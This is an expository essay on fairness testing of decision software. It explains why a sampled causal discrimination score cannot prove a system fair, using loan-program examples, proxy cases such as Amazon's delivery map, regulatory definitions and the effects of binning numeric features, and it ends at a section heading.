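# Testing versus exhaustive verification of fairness: why a sampled causal discrimination score cannot prove a system fair

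## What a causal discrimination score measures

A causal discrimination score is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the share of a decision system's possible inputs for which changing only the protected attributes can change the answer. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race, sex or age, that should not affect the decision. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced the score together with Themis, a program that estimates it by running a system on automatically generated inputs. In one of the paper's illustrations, a tester of sentencing software reports that changing race alone alters the recommendation for 13% of possible inputs.

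A system with a causal discrimination score of exactly zero is causally fair with respect to the chosen attributes and on a stated set of inputs. Buyers and regulators of such software usually want assurance that the score is zero. What the score counts determines whether a set of test runs can ever provide that assurance.

### The two scores

We can treat the decision system as a function *S* that takes a list of features and returns yes or no. For a lender, the features might be sex, race and income, and yes means the applicant gets the loan. The input schema lists the features and the values each may take, and *K* is the set of all inputs the schema allows. Galhotra and colleagues assume that every feature has a limited set of values, so *K* is finite and a tester can count the inputs in it. Income, for example, is recorded as one of a few ranges rather than as an exact amount.

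The tester then picks the protected attributes, *P*, which the mathematics does not determine. Some discrimination is legitimate. Galhotra and colleagues remark that software for recognising cats should discriminate between cats and dogs, and a lender may have good reason to discriminate by income.

Two inputs belong to the same equivalence class if they agree on every feature outside *P*. With race as the only protected attribute, a class is one applicant profile, say a man earning $75,000, repeated once for each race. Write [*k*] for the class that contains the input *k*. A counterexample is a pair of inputs *k* and *k*′ from one class with *S*(*k*) ≠ *S*(*k*′). The causal discrimination score is then

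causal score = (number of inputs *k* in *K* for which some *k*′ in [*k*] has *S*(*k*′) ≠ *S*(*k*)) ÷ (number of inputs in *K*).

Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Themis*, a later paper on the tool, count equivalence classes where the 2017 definition counts inputs. The two counts agree. If a class contains both a yes and a no, every member of it has a partner with the opposite answer, so the whole class counts; if it contains only one answer, none of it does. And when *K* holds every combination of values, all classes are the same size. (The proofs in the 2017 paper use "equivalence class" for something else, the groups of people who share a protected value.)

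A practical advantage of this definition is that testers don't need a record of correct decisions, such as who deserved a loan. They only compare the system's answers to two nearly identical inputs.

"Causal" here refers only to the effect of a program's input on its output, not to effects in a person's life. The tester changes one input and checks whether the output changes. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), changing a protected attribute may also change seemingly neutral attributes that depend on it. The causal discrimination score holds those attributes fixed. A lender that ignores race but relies on postcode therefore scores zero for race, even if the two are closely correlated in its city.

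The older and more familiar measure compares groups. For each combination *a* of protected values, let *p*(*a*) be the fraction of inputs with those values to which the system says yes. Then

group score = largest *p*(*a*) − smallest *p*(*a*).

Angell and colleagues use invented races, such as green and purple, in their examples. If a lender approves 35% of green applicants and 20% of purple ones, its group discrimination score for race is 0.15.

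### A loan program with opposite biases

Angell and colleagues demonstrate their tool on a loan program of ten lines, short enough to check by eye. It branches first on race and then on income:

| Race | $50,000 or less | Above $50,000, up to $100,000 | Above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green or orange | refuse | approve | approve |
| Any other | approve | refuse | approve |

In the second row, a blue applicant qualifies at $40,000, fails at $75,000 and qualifies again at $120,000. No lender would want this rule, but it is a very useful test case. Themis found a counterexample in which the program approves an orange man with an income between $50,000 and $100,000 and refuses a blue man who is otherwise identical.

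In the pair of applicants at $75,000, the orange applicant gets the loan and the blue one does not. The reverse happens in the pair at $40,000. Each race therefore has a 50% approval rate across the four inputs, and the group score is 0. The causal score is 1, because changing the applicant's race changes the decision in both pairs. Adding the top bracket, where everyone gets the loan, leaves the group score at 0 and lowers the causal score to two thirds, if the three brackets carry equal weight.

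Bias in one place can thus cancel out bias in another in the group score. The lecture *Software Fairness* (2023) gives a starker example, a program that approves every green applicant and refuses every purple one in Europe, and does the reverse in Asia. Galhotra and colleagues add a case in which the approval rates match but the procedures differ: a lender approves the 30% of green applicants with the most savings, and a random 30% of the purple ones. The group score is zero, but the causal score is about 0.42 if we assume that the random draw is fixed in advance and unrelated to savings. Only the green member gets the loan in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of classes, and only the purple member does in another 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%.

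Trained systems can behave similarly. Angell and colleagues cite a decision tree that was trained with a method meant to remove gender discrimination but still had a causal score for gender of 11.3%. A learning algorithm trained to equalise the rates for men and women can do so by favouring women in some cases and men in others.

Galhotra and colleagues prove that the group score never exceeds the causal score for the same attributes. In the example above, 35% of green applicants and 20% of purple applicants are approved, and every equivalence class contains one of each. Even if every approved purple applicant shares a class with an approved green one, that leaves 15% of classes in which the green member is approved and the purple member is rejected. A positive group score over the whole of *K* therefore proves that counterexamples exist, but a group score of zero does not show whether they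 exist. The argument requires every combination of values to be present. Among a lender's actual customers, race and income may be correlated, so approval rates can differ by race even though the program ignores race.

### One pair against every class

"The system discriminates" is an existence claim, which is true if *K* contains two inputs in the same equivalence class that get different answers. A single such pair proves it, whether the tester found the pair through a random draw, a tip or a guess. Anyone who doubts the example of the orange and blue applicants can check it by running the loan program on both.

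The claim that a system is causally fair covers every equivalence class. Suppose a schema yields a million classes, and a tester has run every member of 999,999 of them without finding a counterexample. The program might treat all members of the last class alike, or it might reject one and approve the rest. Its score would be zero in the first case and one in a million in the second, but the test log would be identical. Programs with the same log could differ in this way on any untested class, so passed tests prove fairness only if they cover every class. If only 1,000 of the million classes have been tested and passed, the tester can conclude from the log alone only that the score is at most 0.999. Any stronger conclusion depends on how the tester chose the 1,000 classes, and if the choice was random, that conclusion is probabilistic.

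In *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022) criticize Themis because its tests can identify counterexamples but cannot prove that there are none. They also distinguish the fairness property from the score, which is a fraction of inputs and makes sense only where those inputs could in principle be listed. The property that no two inputs differing only in race get different answers still makes sense when incomes vary continuously.

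The general point is much older than fairness testing. In *Structured programming*, a working document dated August 1969, Dijkstra wrote that program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He repeated the statement as a corollary in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), after calculating how long it would take to exhaustively test a university computer's circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ pairs, roughly 18 million billion, at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years.

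The "never" in Dijkstra's remark depends on that arithmetic. When the set of inputs is small, as in the loan program with three income brackets, a tester can run all of them, and testing then does show absence. The remark applies when there are too many inputs to run, which is usually true of a system with a dozen or more features.

A lender might object that it hardly matters what the system would do with nearly all of those inputs, because no real applicant will ever match them. Dijkstra answered the same objection about the multiplier, which would perform practically none of its possible multiplications in its working life. He replied that nobody knows in advance which few it will be asked to do, so all of them must come out right. That seems correct for loan applicants too, but it justifies a claim only about everyone who might apply, not quite about every combination that a schema permits.

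### What the tester can see, and the three possible results

Dijkstra argued in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) that someone who studies a mechanism's internal structure, rather than treating it as a black box, can conclude that if certain cases work, all the others must work too, without running them. For example, the loan program's text never mentions sex, so reading it once proves that the program is causally fair with respect to sex, for every race and every income down to the cent. A tester who could only run the program would have to compare a man and a woman at each combination of the other features, and would have no proof until the last comparison.

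Auditors now describe the difference in terms of access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as being able only to send inputs to the system and read its answers. An auditor with white-box access can also inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed in training, and the intermediate results it computes from an input. The paper puts source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation and data. The distinction between source code and weights matters little for proving fairness, because a program's code determines its answers just as a network's weights and layout do, so "white-box" will cover both from here on. Most outside evaluators currently get black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

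A sampled estimate is enough for some purposes. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and had simulated auditors estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, which is closely related to the group score. The auditors had between 4 and 100 queries per estimate, and their access ranged from only the prediction to all the hidden layers. More queries and a larger estimating model improved the estimates more than deeper access did. This is to be expected, since a modest number of observations can estimate an average fairly well. But on a large input set, more queries do not prove a claim about every equivalence class, because such a claim is not about an average.

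The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction. Auditing searches for a witness, such as a pair of inputs, that violates the fairness criterion, while verification tries to prove that no witness exists within a specified domain. Either kind of check can find a violation, prove fairness, or end undecided.

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) presents a tool that checks neural networks for fairness. The tool encodes two copies of a network, requires their inputs to match on everything except the protected attributes, and uses an SMT solver to search for inputs that make the two outputs differ. (An SMT solver is a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, or proves that none exist.) "SAT" means the solver found such inputs, which are a counterexample. "UNSAT" means none exist in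 the stated range of inputs, which certifies the network as fair in that range. "UNK" (unknown) means the solver ran out of time.

Black-box tests that don't cover every class can end only in "violation found" or "undecided", and even a million passes count as "undecided". White-box access makes a proof possible even when there are far too many inputs to test one by one, but it does not guarantee one. Biswas and Rajan report that a state-of-the-art solver could not settle the question for their networks in days without the simplifications their tool adds.

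## Stating the property, the inputs and the population

Two teams can test the same lending program, make no mistakes, and report causal discrimination scores of 0.67 and 0. The scores may differ because the teams protected different attributes, allowed different feature values or weighted the inputs differently. Testers should write these choices down before the first run, because a score is a fraction of a particular set of inputs and a proof covers only a stated set. A vendor that chooses afterwards can also pick a set on which its program does well.

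### Protected attributes, singly and together

The law often supplies the list of protected attributes. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, for example, prohibits creditors from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, as Chockler and Halpern note in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (2022). The tester has to decide which other attributes to include, if any.

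With several protected attributes, a tester can vary them one at a time or together. For example, suppose a program refuses purple women and approves everyone else, and its applicants are of four races and two sexes in equal proportions. Changing race alone can change the decision only for women, so the score for race is 0.5. Changing sex alone can change the decision only for purple applicants, so the score for sex is 0.25. If both may change, the score is 1, because every applicant either is a purple woman or can be changed into one.

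Galhotra and colleagues prove that adding an attribute to the protected list never lowers the score, since any counterexample for race alone is also a counterexample for race and sex together. The example of the purple women shows that the score for two attributes together can even exceed the sum of their separate scores.

If changing race never alters the decision, and changing sex never does, then changing both cannot alter it either. A green man gets the same decision as a purple man, who gets the same decision as a purple woman. But this reasoning requires the purple man to be in the input set. If the set contains only green men and purple women, race and sex each score zero because no two people differ in only race or only sex, even if the program refuses every woman.

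A similar problem arises in law, which, according to *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, recognises multiple discrimination but not intersectional discrimination. A non-white woman faces multiple discrimination if she is treated worse as a woman and, separately, as a non-white person, and intersectional discrimination if she is treated worse because of the combination. In the paper's experiments, tests for multiple discrimination failed to capture intersectional discrimination.

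### Every combination, or the people who apply

The full input set contains every combination of values the schema allows, including combinations that describe people who cannot exist. Suppose a schema has four age ranges (18–29, 30–44, 45–59, 60 and over) and four ranges for years in work (0–10, 11–20, 21–30, over 30). Of the 16 combinations, 3 are impossible or nearly so, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years in work. A program that discriminated only in those three would score 0.19, although it would harm almost nobody.

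A bank may therefore prefer to count only applications like those of its customers. Galhotra and colleagues use the term "apparent discrimination" for the group or causal score computed on a subset of the inputs. An operational profile, which describes how often each input occurs in use, can define the subset. Using a subset removes the impossible people, but it can also hide violations.

The loan program with four races (green, orange, blue and purple) refuses green and orange applicants in the bottom income bracket, and blue and purple applicants in the middle one. If people learn this, those who expect a refusal may stop applying. Suppose that a year's 1,000 applicants are 100 blue and purple people in the bottom bracket, 100 green and orange people in the middle bracket, and 800 people of all races in the top bracket. The program approves all of them.

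| Inputs counted | Compared with | Causal score for race |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 combinations of race and income, equally weighted | the same income with every other race | 8/12 ≈ 0.67 |
| The 1,000 applicants | the same income with every other race, whether or not such a person applied | 200/1,000 = 0.20 |
| The 1,000 applicants | only other people among the 1,000 | 0 |

The definition of apparent causal discrimination, taken literally, gives the zero in the bottom row, because both members of a pair must belong to the subset. A bank could truthfully report that score even though the program would have refused each of the 200 poorer applicants if they had been of some other race. The middle row seems the better measure for a realistic population. It counts only real applicants, but the tester constructs their missing partners.

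A score of zero on the full set carries over to every subset, since any pair in the subset is also in the full set. A zero on a subset does not carry over to the full set. Scores above zero can move either way: if nobody from the top bracket applied, the score in the middle row would be 1. (The same goes for any bound on the score.)

Group scores behave differently because a realistic population can create a difference that the full set lacks. For example, a lender might ignore age and approve only applicants who earn over $100,000. If 60% of its older applicants and 30% of its younger ones earn that much, the apparent group score for age is 0.30. On the full set, where every income is equally common at every age, the score is 0.

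Themis accepts an operational profile but gives no confidence figure for the resulting score. Galhotra and colleagues explain that the score is only as reliable as the developers' belief that the profile matches real use.

### A proof that needs no tests

Reading the loan program once was enough to show that it treats the sexes alike. The same argument works for any system that never reads the protected attribute. If the system computes its answer only from *r*, the features outside *P*, then *S*(*k*) = *g*(*r*) for some function *g*. Two members of an equivalence class have the same *r* by definition, so they get the same answer. The score is therefore exactly zero for every class, under any weighting, even when features have infinitely many values.

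The proof has to cover the whole path from the application form to the decision, so the written specification should state where the system begins. Chockler and Halpern describe a bank that converts salaries from many currencies to an internal unit and, in doing so, replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women. A salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The bank's model has no input field called gender, but it can base its decision entirely on gender. A tester who feeds converted salaries into the model and treats salary as one more independent feature will find a score of zero, even though a test that starts from the application form can find the discrimination.

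A tester can prove that a system is causally fair with respect to race by withholding race from it. If the system runs in isolation on forms that record neither race nor anything computed from it, no code inside can read race. Finding code that reads race does not prove a program causally unfair, because the program might add ten points for one race and subtract them two lines later.

### Proxies and Amazon's delivery map

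A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected attribute without being computed from it, such as a postcode in a segregated city. A system that sorts people only by a proxy has a causal score of zero.

Galhotra and colleagues use Amazon's same-day delivery service as their example. In 2016 Bloomberg reporters copied the eligible ZIP codes from the source code of Amazon's website and joined them to census data, according to Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016). In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service, according to MIT Technology Review (2016). In Boston, the service reached the ZIP codes surrounding Roxbury but not Roxbury itself, whose population was about 59% black and 15% white, Darrow (2016) reported in *Amazon Prime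 Relents on Same-Day Delivery to Roxbury*. Income does not fully explain these exclusions, since *Is Amazon Prime Too White?* (Brueck, 2016) reports that some of the excluded neighbourhoods had household incomes at least as high as those Amazon served.

Amazon said it did not use race. Its stated criteria were the concentration of Prime members in an area, the distance to a warehouse and whether delivery partners could serve it. If that account is right, the system's causal score for race was zero. Its apparent group score was above zero, and would be 0.40 if, for example, 80% of a city's white residents and 40% of its black residents had the service.

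Galhotra and colleagues write that Themis could have detected the discrimination before launch. That is true of the apparent group score, if someone had supplied the census data, but no number of causal tests would have found anything. Within days of the report, Amazon announced that it would extend the service to Roxbury.

In December 2024, the District of Columbia sued Amazon, alleging that it had secretly stopped its fastest deliveries to two predominantly Black ZIP codes while still charging residents for Prime (Hadero, 2024, *Lawsuit*). Amazon settled for $8.25 million (Brown, 2026, *Amazon to Pay $8.25 Million After D.C. Accused Company of Shortchanging Ward*). The legal issue was concealment from paying customers, not race. A delivery rule that uses only the ZIP code would also have a causal score of zero for race.

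Testers could add the postcode to the protected list, and the score for race and postcode together would expose such a rule. But if they added distance to a warehouse, decisions based on ordinary logistics would count as discrimination, so somebody has to decide which inputs correlated with race a system may use.

### What a regulator has to settle

Chockler and Halpern give that decision to a regulator who certifies a bank's lending system. The bank may keep its model secret, but it must give the regulator black-box access and disclose what data it collects and from where, which inputs the model takes, and how the data is turned into inputs. The regulator names the sensitive variables, usually from the law. She then decides whether inputs such as salary are "allowed", meaning that the bank may use them even though they correlate with a sensitive variable.

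The bank must show business necessity to have an input allowed, which can be contentious. In one of the paper's examples, a state government prefers job applicants from prestigious universities because such applicants have done best in the past, and this disadvantages African-American applicants. Chockler and Halpern expect lawsuits over such choices.

Under their definition, a system is fair if changing only the sensitive values in an applicant's data never changes the decision, whatever the starting data. The model's inputs are recomputed after the change, except for the allowed inputs, which keep their original values. If there are no allowed inputs and the rule that computes the inputs passes the data through unaltered, this definition is the same as causal fairness.

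Changing the list of allowed inputs can change whether a system counts as fair. In a deliberately crude example, the data rule sets salary to low for women and high for men, and the bank approves anyone who has a high salary or wants a small loan. If salary is not an allowed input, changing a woman's gender also raises her salary and can turn a rejection into an approval, so the system counts as unfair. If salary is allowed, it stays fixed when gender changes, so the decision stays the same and the system counts as fair.

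Allowing an input can also make a fair system count as unfair. Suppose the bank has another input, impulsivity, which is low for women and high for men, and it approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. Everyone gets a loan, which is fair. If salary is then allowed, a woman's low salary stays fixed while the change of gender raises her impulsivity, and the bank refuses her. The system now counts as unfair, although no real applicant would be refused.

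This definition still misses many proxies. A bank might learn from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. In life, religion influences the holidays, but editing the religion field in the bank's file does not change what the applicant posted. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a separate test, which compares two probabilities among the applicants:

|Pr(sensitive value, given allowed inputs) − Pr(sensitive value, given allowed and disallowed inputs)| ÷ standard deviation of the sensitive variable < *ε*.

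The regulator sets the threshold *ε*. Suppose half of all applicants are women, which makes the standard deviation 0.5, and 80% of those who follow certain bloggers are women. With no allowed inputs, the result is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, far above a threshold of, say, 0.1. The test must also cover combinations of inputs, because several weak clues can together reveal a person's gender. The test works only where enough applicants share a combination. The bank may also have better learning software than the regulator and find correlations she misses, a problem that Chockler and Halpern leave open.

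The proxy test depends on who applies, so the regulator must also decide whose data to use. Chockler and Halpern suggest starting with the bank's training data, then regularly checking applications received after launch. They would also use applicants for the fairness check, arguing that "we care only about the settings that actually arise for applicants". With 1,000 yes-or-no inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and they prove that deciding fairness for all of them is co-NP-complete, as hard as checking that a logical formula is true for every assignment of its variables.

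A regulator can easily check one applicant by trying the few possible combinations of sensitive values. If a bank has 50,000 applications on file and there are eight such combinations, 400,000 runs are enough to check them all. This is exhaustive verification on a stated set, and it may be the most useful kind for a regulator, although it does not cover next year's applicants.

### Choosing the comparison person

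All of these tests compare an applicant with somebody else, and Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, ask who that should be. In their example, a university awards tenure on publications alone and turns down Clara and Mike, who have 12 each. If Mike is the right comparison, the decision shows no discrimination against Clara. But Clara is a mother, and research suggests that having children reduces how much women in academia publish in a way that it does not for men. Vincent, who got tenure with 18 publications, may be closer to what Clara would have been as a man.

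Mike is the *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") comparison, which differs from Clara only in the protected attribute. The causal discrimination score uses this comparison. Vincent is the *mutatis mutandis* comparison, which also makes the necessary changes to whatever the attribute influences.

The case for Mike is largely practical. A tester can create him by editing one field, without a theory of how gender affects careers, and he works well for detecting direct discrimination, where the decision-maker uses the attribute itself. Álvarez and Ruggieri accept that he may sometimes be the only comparison available, and think he may be enough for an orchestra audition behind a screen, where the judges hear only the playing, which gender should not affect.

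The case for Vincent draws on the legal scholar Kohler-Hausmann, who argues that race and gender shape the rest of a person's life. Imagining a white applicant identical in every other respect to a black one assumes that the black applicant would have ended up in the same circumstances if white. Álvarez and Ruggieri add that EU law aims for substantive equality, which requires changing unequal conditions as well as treating like cases alike.

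To construct Vincent, a tester needs a causal model, a set of equations for how the protected attribute affects the other features. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* gives the example of a bank that uses only salary and account balance and rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. Under the paper's model, her male counterpart has a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. The bank's causal score for gender is zero because it doesn't use gender as an input, but the two applicants may well get different decisions.

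Álvarez and Ruggieri used records of 21,790 law school applicants to measure how much the choice matters. Their simulated school admits anyone whose weighted sum of undergraduate grades (60%) and admission test score (40%) exceeds 20.8. For each non-white applicant, they took the 50 most similar non-white applicants and 50 white ones, and recorded a potential case of discrimination if the school rejected more of the non-white group. They found 61 such cases when they chose the white applicants for similarity to the applicant's actual record, and 337 when they chose them for similarity to the record the causal model predicts for the applicant as a white person.

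The simulated school does not use race, so a strict comparison that changed only race would have found no cases. The 61 cases arose because the applicants compared were similar but not identical. The larger number depends heavily on the causal model, in which being white adds about 0.22 grade points and 4.64 test points. This raises the weighted sum by 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 4.64 ≈ 2, which is large against a maximum of about 22. For gender, the modelled effect is much smaller, and the two methods found 229 and 253 cases.

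The adjusted comparison requires people to agree on the model first, and Álvarez and Ruggieri concede that no shared ground truth exists. The unadjusted comparison has a clear advantage for a claim that a second team can check, as long as nobody presents a score of zero as proof that the system has no indirect effects.

### A specification for the loan program

These choices are enough for another team to repeat a test of the loan program.

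| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| System | The ten-line program that Angell and colleagues published, run directly on the application data |
| Output | Approve or refuse |
| Sex | Male, female |
| Race | Green, orange, blue, purple |
| Income | $40,000, $75,000 and $120,000, one for each bracket, with boundaries at $50,000 and $100,000 |
| Protected attributes | Race; sex; race and sex together (three separate scores) |
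| Input set | All 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 combinations |
| Weights | 1/24 each |
| Comparison | Every member of the same equivalence class, whether or not such a person has applied; no adjustment of other features |
| Result | The exact fraction of inputs; "causally fair" only if it is 0 |
| Outside the claim | Proxies, and how common each combination is among real applicants |

The score for race is again two thirds (16 of the 24 inputs), and so is the score for race and sex together. Both scores depend on how the specification divides income into brackets, because each bracket gets equal weight. The score for sex is 0 under any division.

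Angell and colleagues' own run on random inputs gave a score of 66.9% for race and an approval rate of 49.6% in the middle bracket. That approval rate fits a list of four races that includes green and orange. With a fifth race on the list, the score would still be two thirds, but the approval rate would fall to 40%.

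## Dividing features into bins and running every case

The specification for the loan program allows three incomes, although a real applicant can earn any amount. Each stands for a bin, a range of numeric values that the tester treats as one. Binning makes the input set small enough to count and, for a small system, to run in full. What a full run proves about the incomes in between depends on where the tester puts the bin boundaries.

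### Why the score needs a finite list

The causal discrimination score is a fraction of a finite set of inputs, so it is undefined if income can be any real number. Galhotra and colleagues propose dividing such features into bins. Their example separates applicants under 40 from those over 40, which leaves out anyone who is exactly 40. The gap is harmless in an illustration, but a tester who copied those bins into a schema would never test a 40-year-old. Angell and colleagues put 40-year-olds in the younger bin.

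Every number in a computer has finitely many possible values, but there can be too many to test. Incomes of up to $200,000, recorded to the cent, take about 20 million values, and adding savings over the same range and also to the cent gives about 400 trillion combinations. So testers need bins to reduce the number of runs, even where the score is well defined.

Numeric outputs need similar treatment. Galhotra and colleagues let the tester supply an output distance function, which measures how far apart two outputs are. For software that sets interest rates, a tester might count two rates as different only if they are at least 0.1 percentage points apart.

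### The procedure

1. Choose the cut points for each numeric feature. Dividing a feature into *k* bins takes *k* − 1 cut points, and the schema should state which bin each cut point itself belongs to.
2. Choose the value that the system will receive for each bin. It can be a fixed representative, such as the midpoint, or a random draw from the bin.
3. List the cells. A cell is one combination of bins or values, one for each feature.
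4. Run the system once on each cell and store the answer.
5. Group the cells that agree on everything except the protected attributes. Each group is the binned version of an equivalence class, and it is mixed if it contains both a yes and a no. With equal weights, the causal score is the number of mixed classes divided by the number of classes.

There are two common ways to choose cut points without looking at the system. Equal-width binning, which *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025) describes as a long-standing standard tool, gives every bin the same length. Equal-frequency binning puts about the same number of people in each bin.

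Some researchers also want every bin to have roughly the same racial mix as the whole data set. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) measures the bias of a bin as the gap between a group's share of that bin and its share of the data. If 30% of all applicants are purple but 45% of those in the bottom income bracket are, that bracket has a bias of 0.15. Such imbalances can distort comparisons made from records, but they don't affect a causal test because the tester creates an applicant of every race in every bin.

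A tester who draws random values in step 2 must give the same value to every member of a class. Suppose a lender accepts applications from people aged 18 to 77, treats men and women alike, and refuses everyone under 25. In a bin for ages 18 to 39, 7 of the 22 ages lead to a refusal. If the tester draws one age for the man and another for the woman, the lender's decisions differ in 2 × 7/22 × 15/22 ≈ 43% of pairs, so the lender looks heavily biased even though it ignores sex. Themis avoids this mistake by fixing the unprotected values first and then going through the protected values.

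### Exact scores for the loan program

The specification gives 24 cells, so a tester needs only 24 runs.

| Attributes changed | Equivalence classes | Mixed classes | Causal score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 6 | 4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Sex | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race and sex | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Income | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last row treats income as if it were protected. The program approves half of the races in the bottom bracket, the other half in the middle bracket and everyone in the top bracket. The approval rates are 50%, 50% and 100%, so the group score is 1/2. The causal score is 1 because every applicant would be approved in two brackets and rejected in the third.

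These scores have no margin of error. Angell and colleagues' random tests came close to them, giving a group score of 50.4% for income, for example. The exact group score of 1/2 for income depends on half of the races being in each branch of the program. With a fifth race, the middle bracket's approval rate would be lower, at 40%, which would raise the group score for income to 0.6.

All four rows come from the same 24 stored answers. Once the table of answers is complete, a tester can choose a different protected attribute or change the weights without running the program again.

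Suppose 20% of applicants fall in the bottom bracket, 50% in the middle and 30% in the top. If the tester weights the brackets by these shares, the causal score for race becomes 20% + 50% = 70%. The group score for race changes much more, from 0 to 0.30, because the program now approves 80% of green and orange applicants and 50% of blue and purple ones. The two biases had cancelled out exactly only because the bottom and middle brackets had equal weight.

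### A rule that falls between the test values

A program might approve everyone aged 18 to 77 except women aged 36 to 39. Sex would then change the decision at 4 of the 60 possible ages, so the causal score for sex would be 4/60, or about 6.7%.

A tester divides age into 18–39 and 40–77 and uses ages 30 and 55 to represent the two bins. This gives four cells, a man and a woman at each age, and the program approves all four. Having run every cell, the tester reports a causal score of zero. That score is correct for applicants aged 30 or 55 but wrong for the full range of ages. Adding other features does not help, because even with a million cells, every applicant in the test is still 30 or 55.

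Random values work better. A single draw from the lower bin has a 4/22, or 18%, chance of being an age from 36 to 39. If the other features produce ten classes in that bin and the tester draws an age for each, the chance that at least one draw reveals the rule is 1 − (18/22)¹⁰ ≈ 87%. But the tester is then sampling ages within each class, so the run is no longer exhaustive in any useful sense.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, analysed this problem for software testing in general. Testers often divide a program's inputs into classes and try a few from each. This works perfectly only if each class is homogeneous, meaning that either all of its members make the program fail or none do. After a failure in use, someone can always point to a finer division that would have separated the failing inputs from the rest. Hamlet and Taylor compare this to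 an archer who shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow. The possibility of a finer division is little help to testers beforehand, because they don't yet know where the fault is.

They also observe that finer divisions help little if one large mixed class remains. In the example, a tester could split the upper bin into 38 separate years and run them all, but age 30 would still be the only age tested in the lower bin, and the score would still be zero.

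Debelak (2026) gives a similar warning in *FairTree* about tools that search records for groups whose outcomes a model predicts badly. An unfortunate choice of bins can make such a tool miss a small group entirely. One version of Debelak's program avoids bins by trying every split between consecutive values in the data, but it looks for differences in prediction error among recorded people and does not construct counterexamples.

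### Ages that the test never compares

Binning can cause a much larger error when the binned feature is itself protected. If age is now the protected attribute for the lender that refuses everyone under 25, every equivalence class contains applicants of all 60 ages, so every class is mixed and the causal score is 1. When ages 30 and 55 stand for the two bins, every test case is approved and the score is 0.

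In this case binning changes the score from the highest possible to the lowest. Choosing a different representative age, such as 20, would have revealed the discrimination. But a test with two bins never compares two people from the same bin, so it can miss any rule that treats a 20-year-old differently from a 35-year-old but treats the two chosen ages alike.

This kind of binning is common in research on fair machine learning. Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2017), in *Fair Forests*, note that earlier studies reduced age to two values, split at 25 in a German credit data set and at 65 in a set of hospital records. They propose trying every possible threshold and taking the largest difference between the average predictions above and below it. Suppose applicants are aged 20 to 69 in equal numbers and a lender refuses everyone aged 60 or over. Splitting at 25 gives approval rates of 100% for the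 younger group and 78% for the older group, a difference of 0.22, while splitting at 60 gives a difference of 1.

This measure still compares only two groups at a time. If the lender refuses only people in their forties, the best single threshold gives a difference of about 0.33, although the causal score for age is 1.

How to group ages depends partly on what people want to protect. *Fair Enough?* (2023) treats as an open problem whether every year of age should be a separate group or a few broad groups are enough, such as under 30, 30 to 60 and over 60. The paper warns that the choice can significantly affect how much discrimination an assessment finds. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) proposes grouping people by the level of discrimination. For skin colour, the method replaces ready-made categories such as "pale" and "not pale" with groups inside which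 the level of discrimination is uniform. This seems a good way to describe discrimination already measured, but it is less useful to a tester who wants to show that there is none.

When age is the protected attribute, the safest choice for a causal test is to use one value per year. Each class then has 60 members instead of 2, so the test takes 30 times as many runs. If a tester has to reduce the number of runs, the protected attribute is probably the worst one to divide into coarser bins, because an error there can affect every class at once.

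### What gets equal weight

Even with well-placed bins, a tester can weight them in several ways. Here is the causal score for race in the loan program again.

| What gets equal weight | Bottom, middle and top brackets | Causal score for race |
|---|---|---|
| Each bin | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Each dollar of income, from $0 to $200,000 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each dollar of income, from $0 to $1,000,000 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.10 |
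| Each person, in the population above | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.70 |

The program is the same in every row, so the score falls from 0.50 to 0.10 only because the schema allows higher incomes, at which the program approves everyone.

Equal weight per bin is the easiest weighting scheme to manipulate. If a vendor divides the top bracket into ten bins and leaves the other two alone, only 2 of the 12 bins are affected and the score drops to 0.17. Anyone who reads a score should therefore ask for the bins and their weights.

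Counting each bin equally gives equal weight to each dollar of the income range if the bins are equal-width, and to each person if they are equal-frequency. But choosing the bins to get a particular weighting moves the cut points. Three equal-frequency bins for the population in the table would have cut points at the 33rd and 67th percentiles of income, which both lie inside the middle bracket. The first bin would then contain people from both the bottom and middle brackets, which the program treats in opposite ways.

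The choice of weights affects how large a score is, but not whether it is zero, provided every cell gets some weight. If no class is mixed, the score is zero under all of these weightings.

### When binning loses nothing

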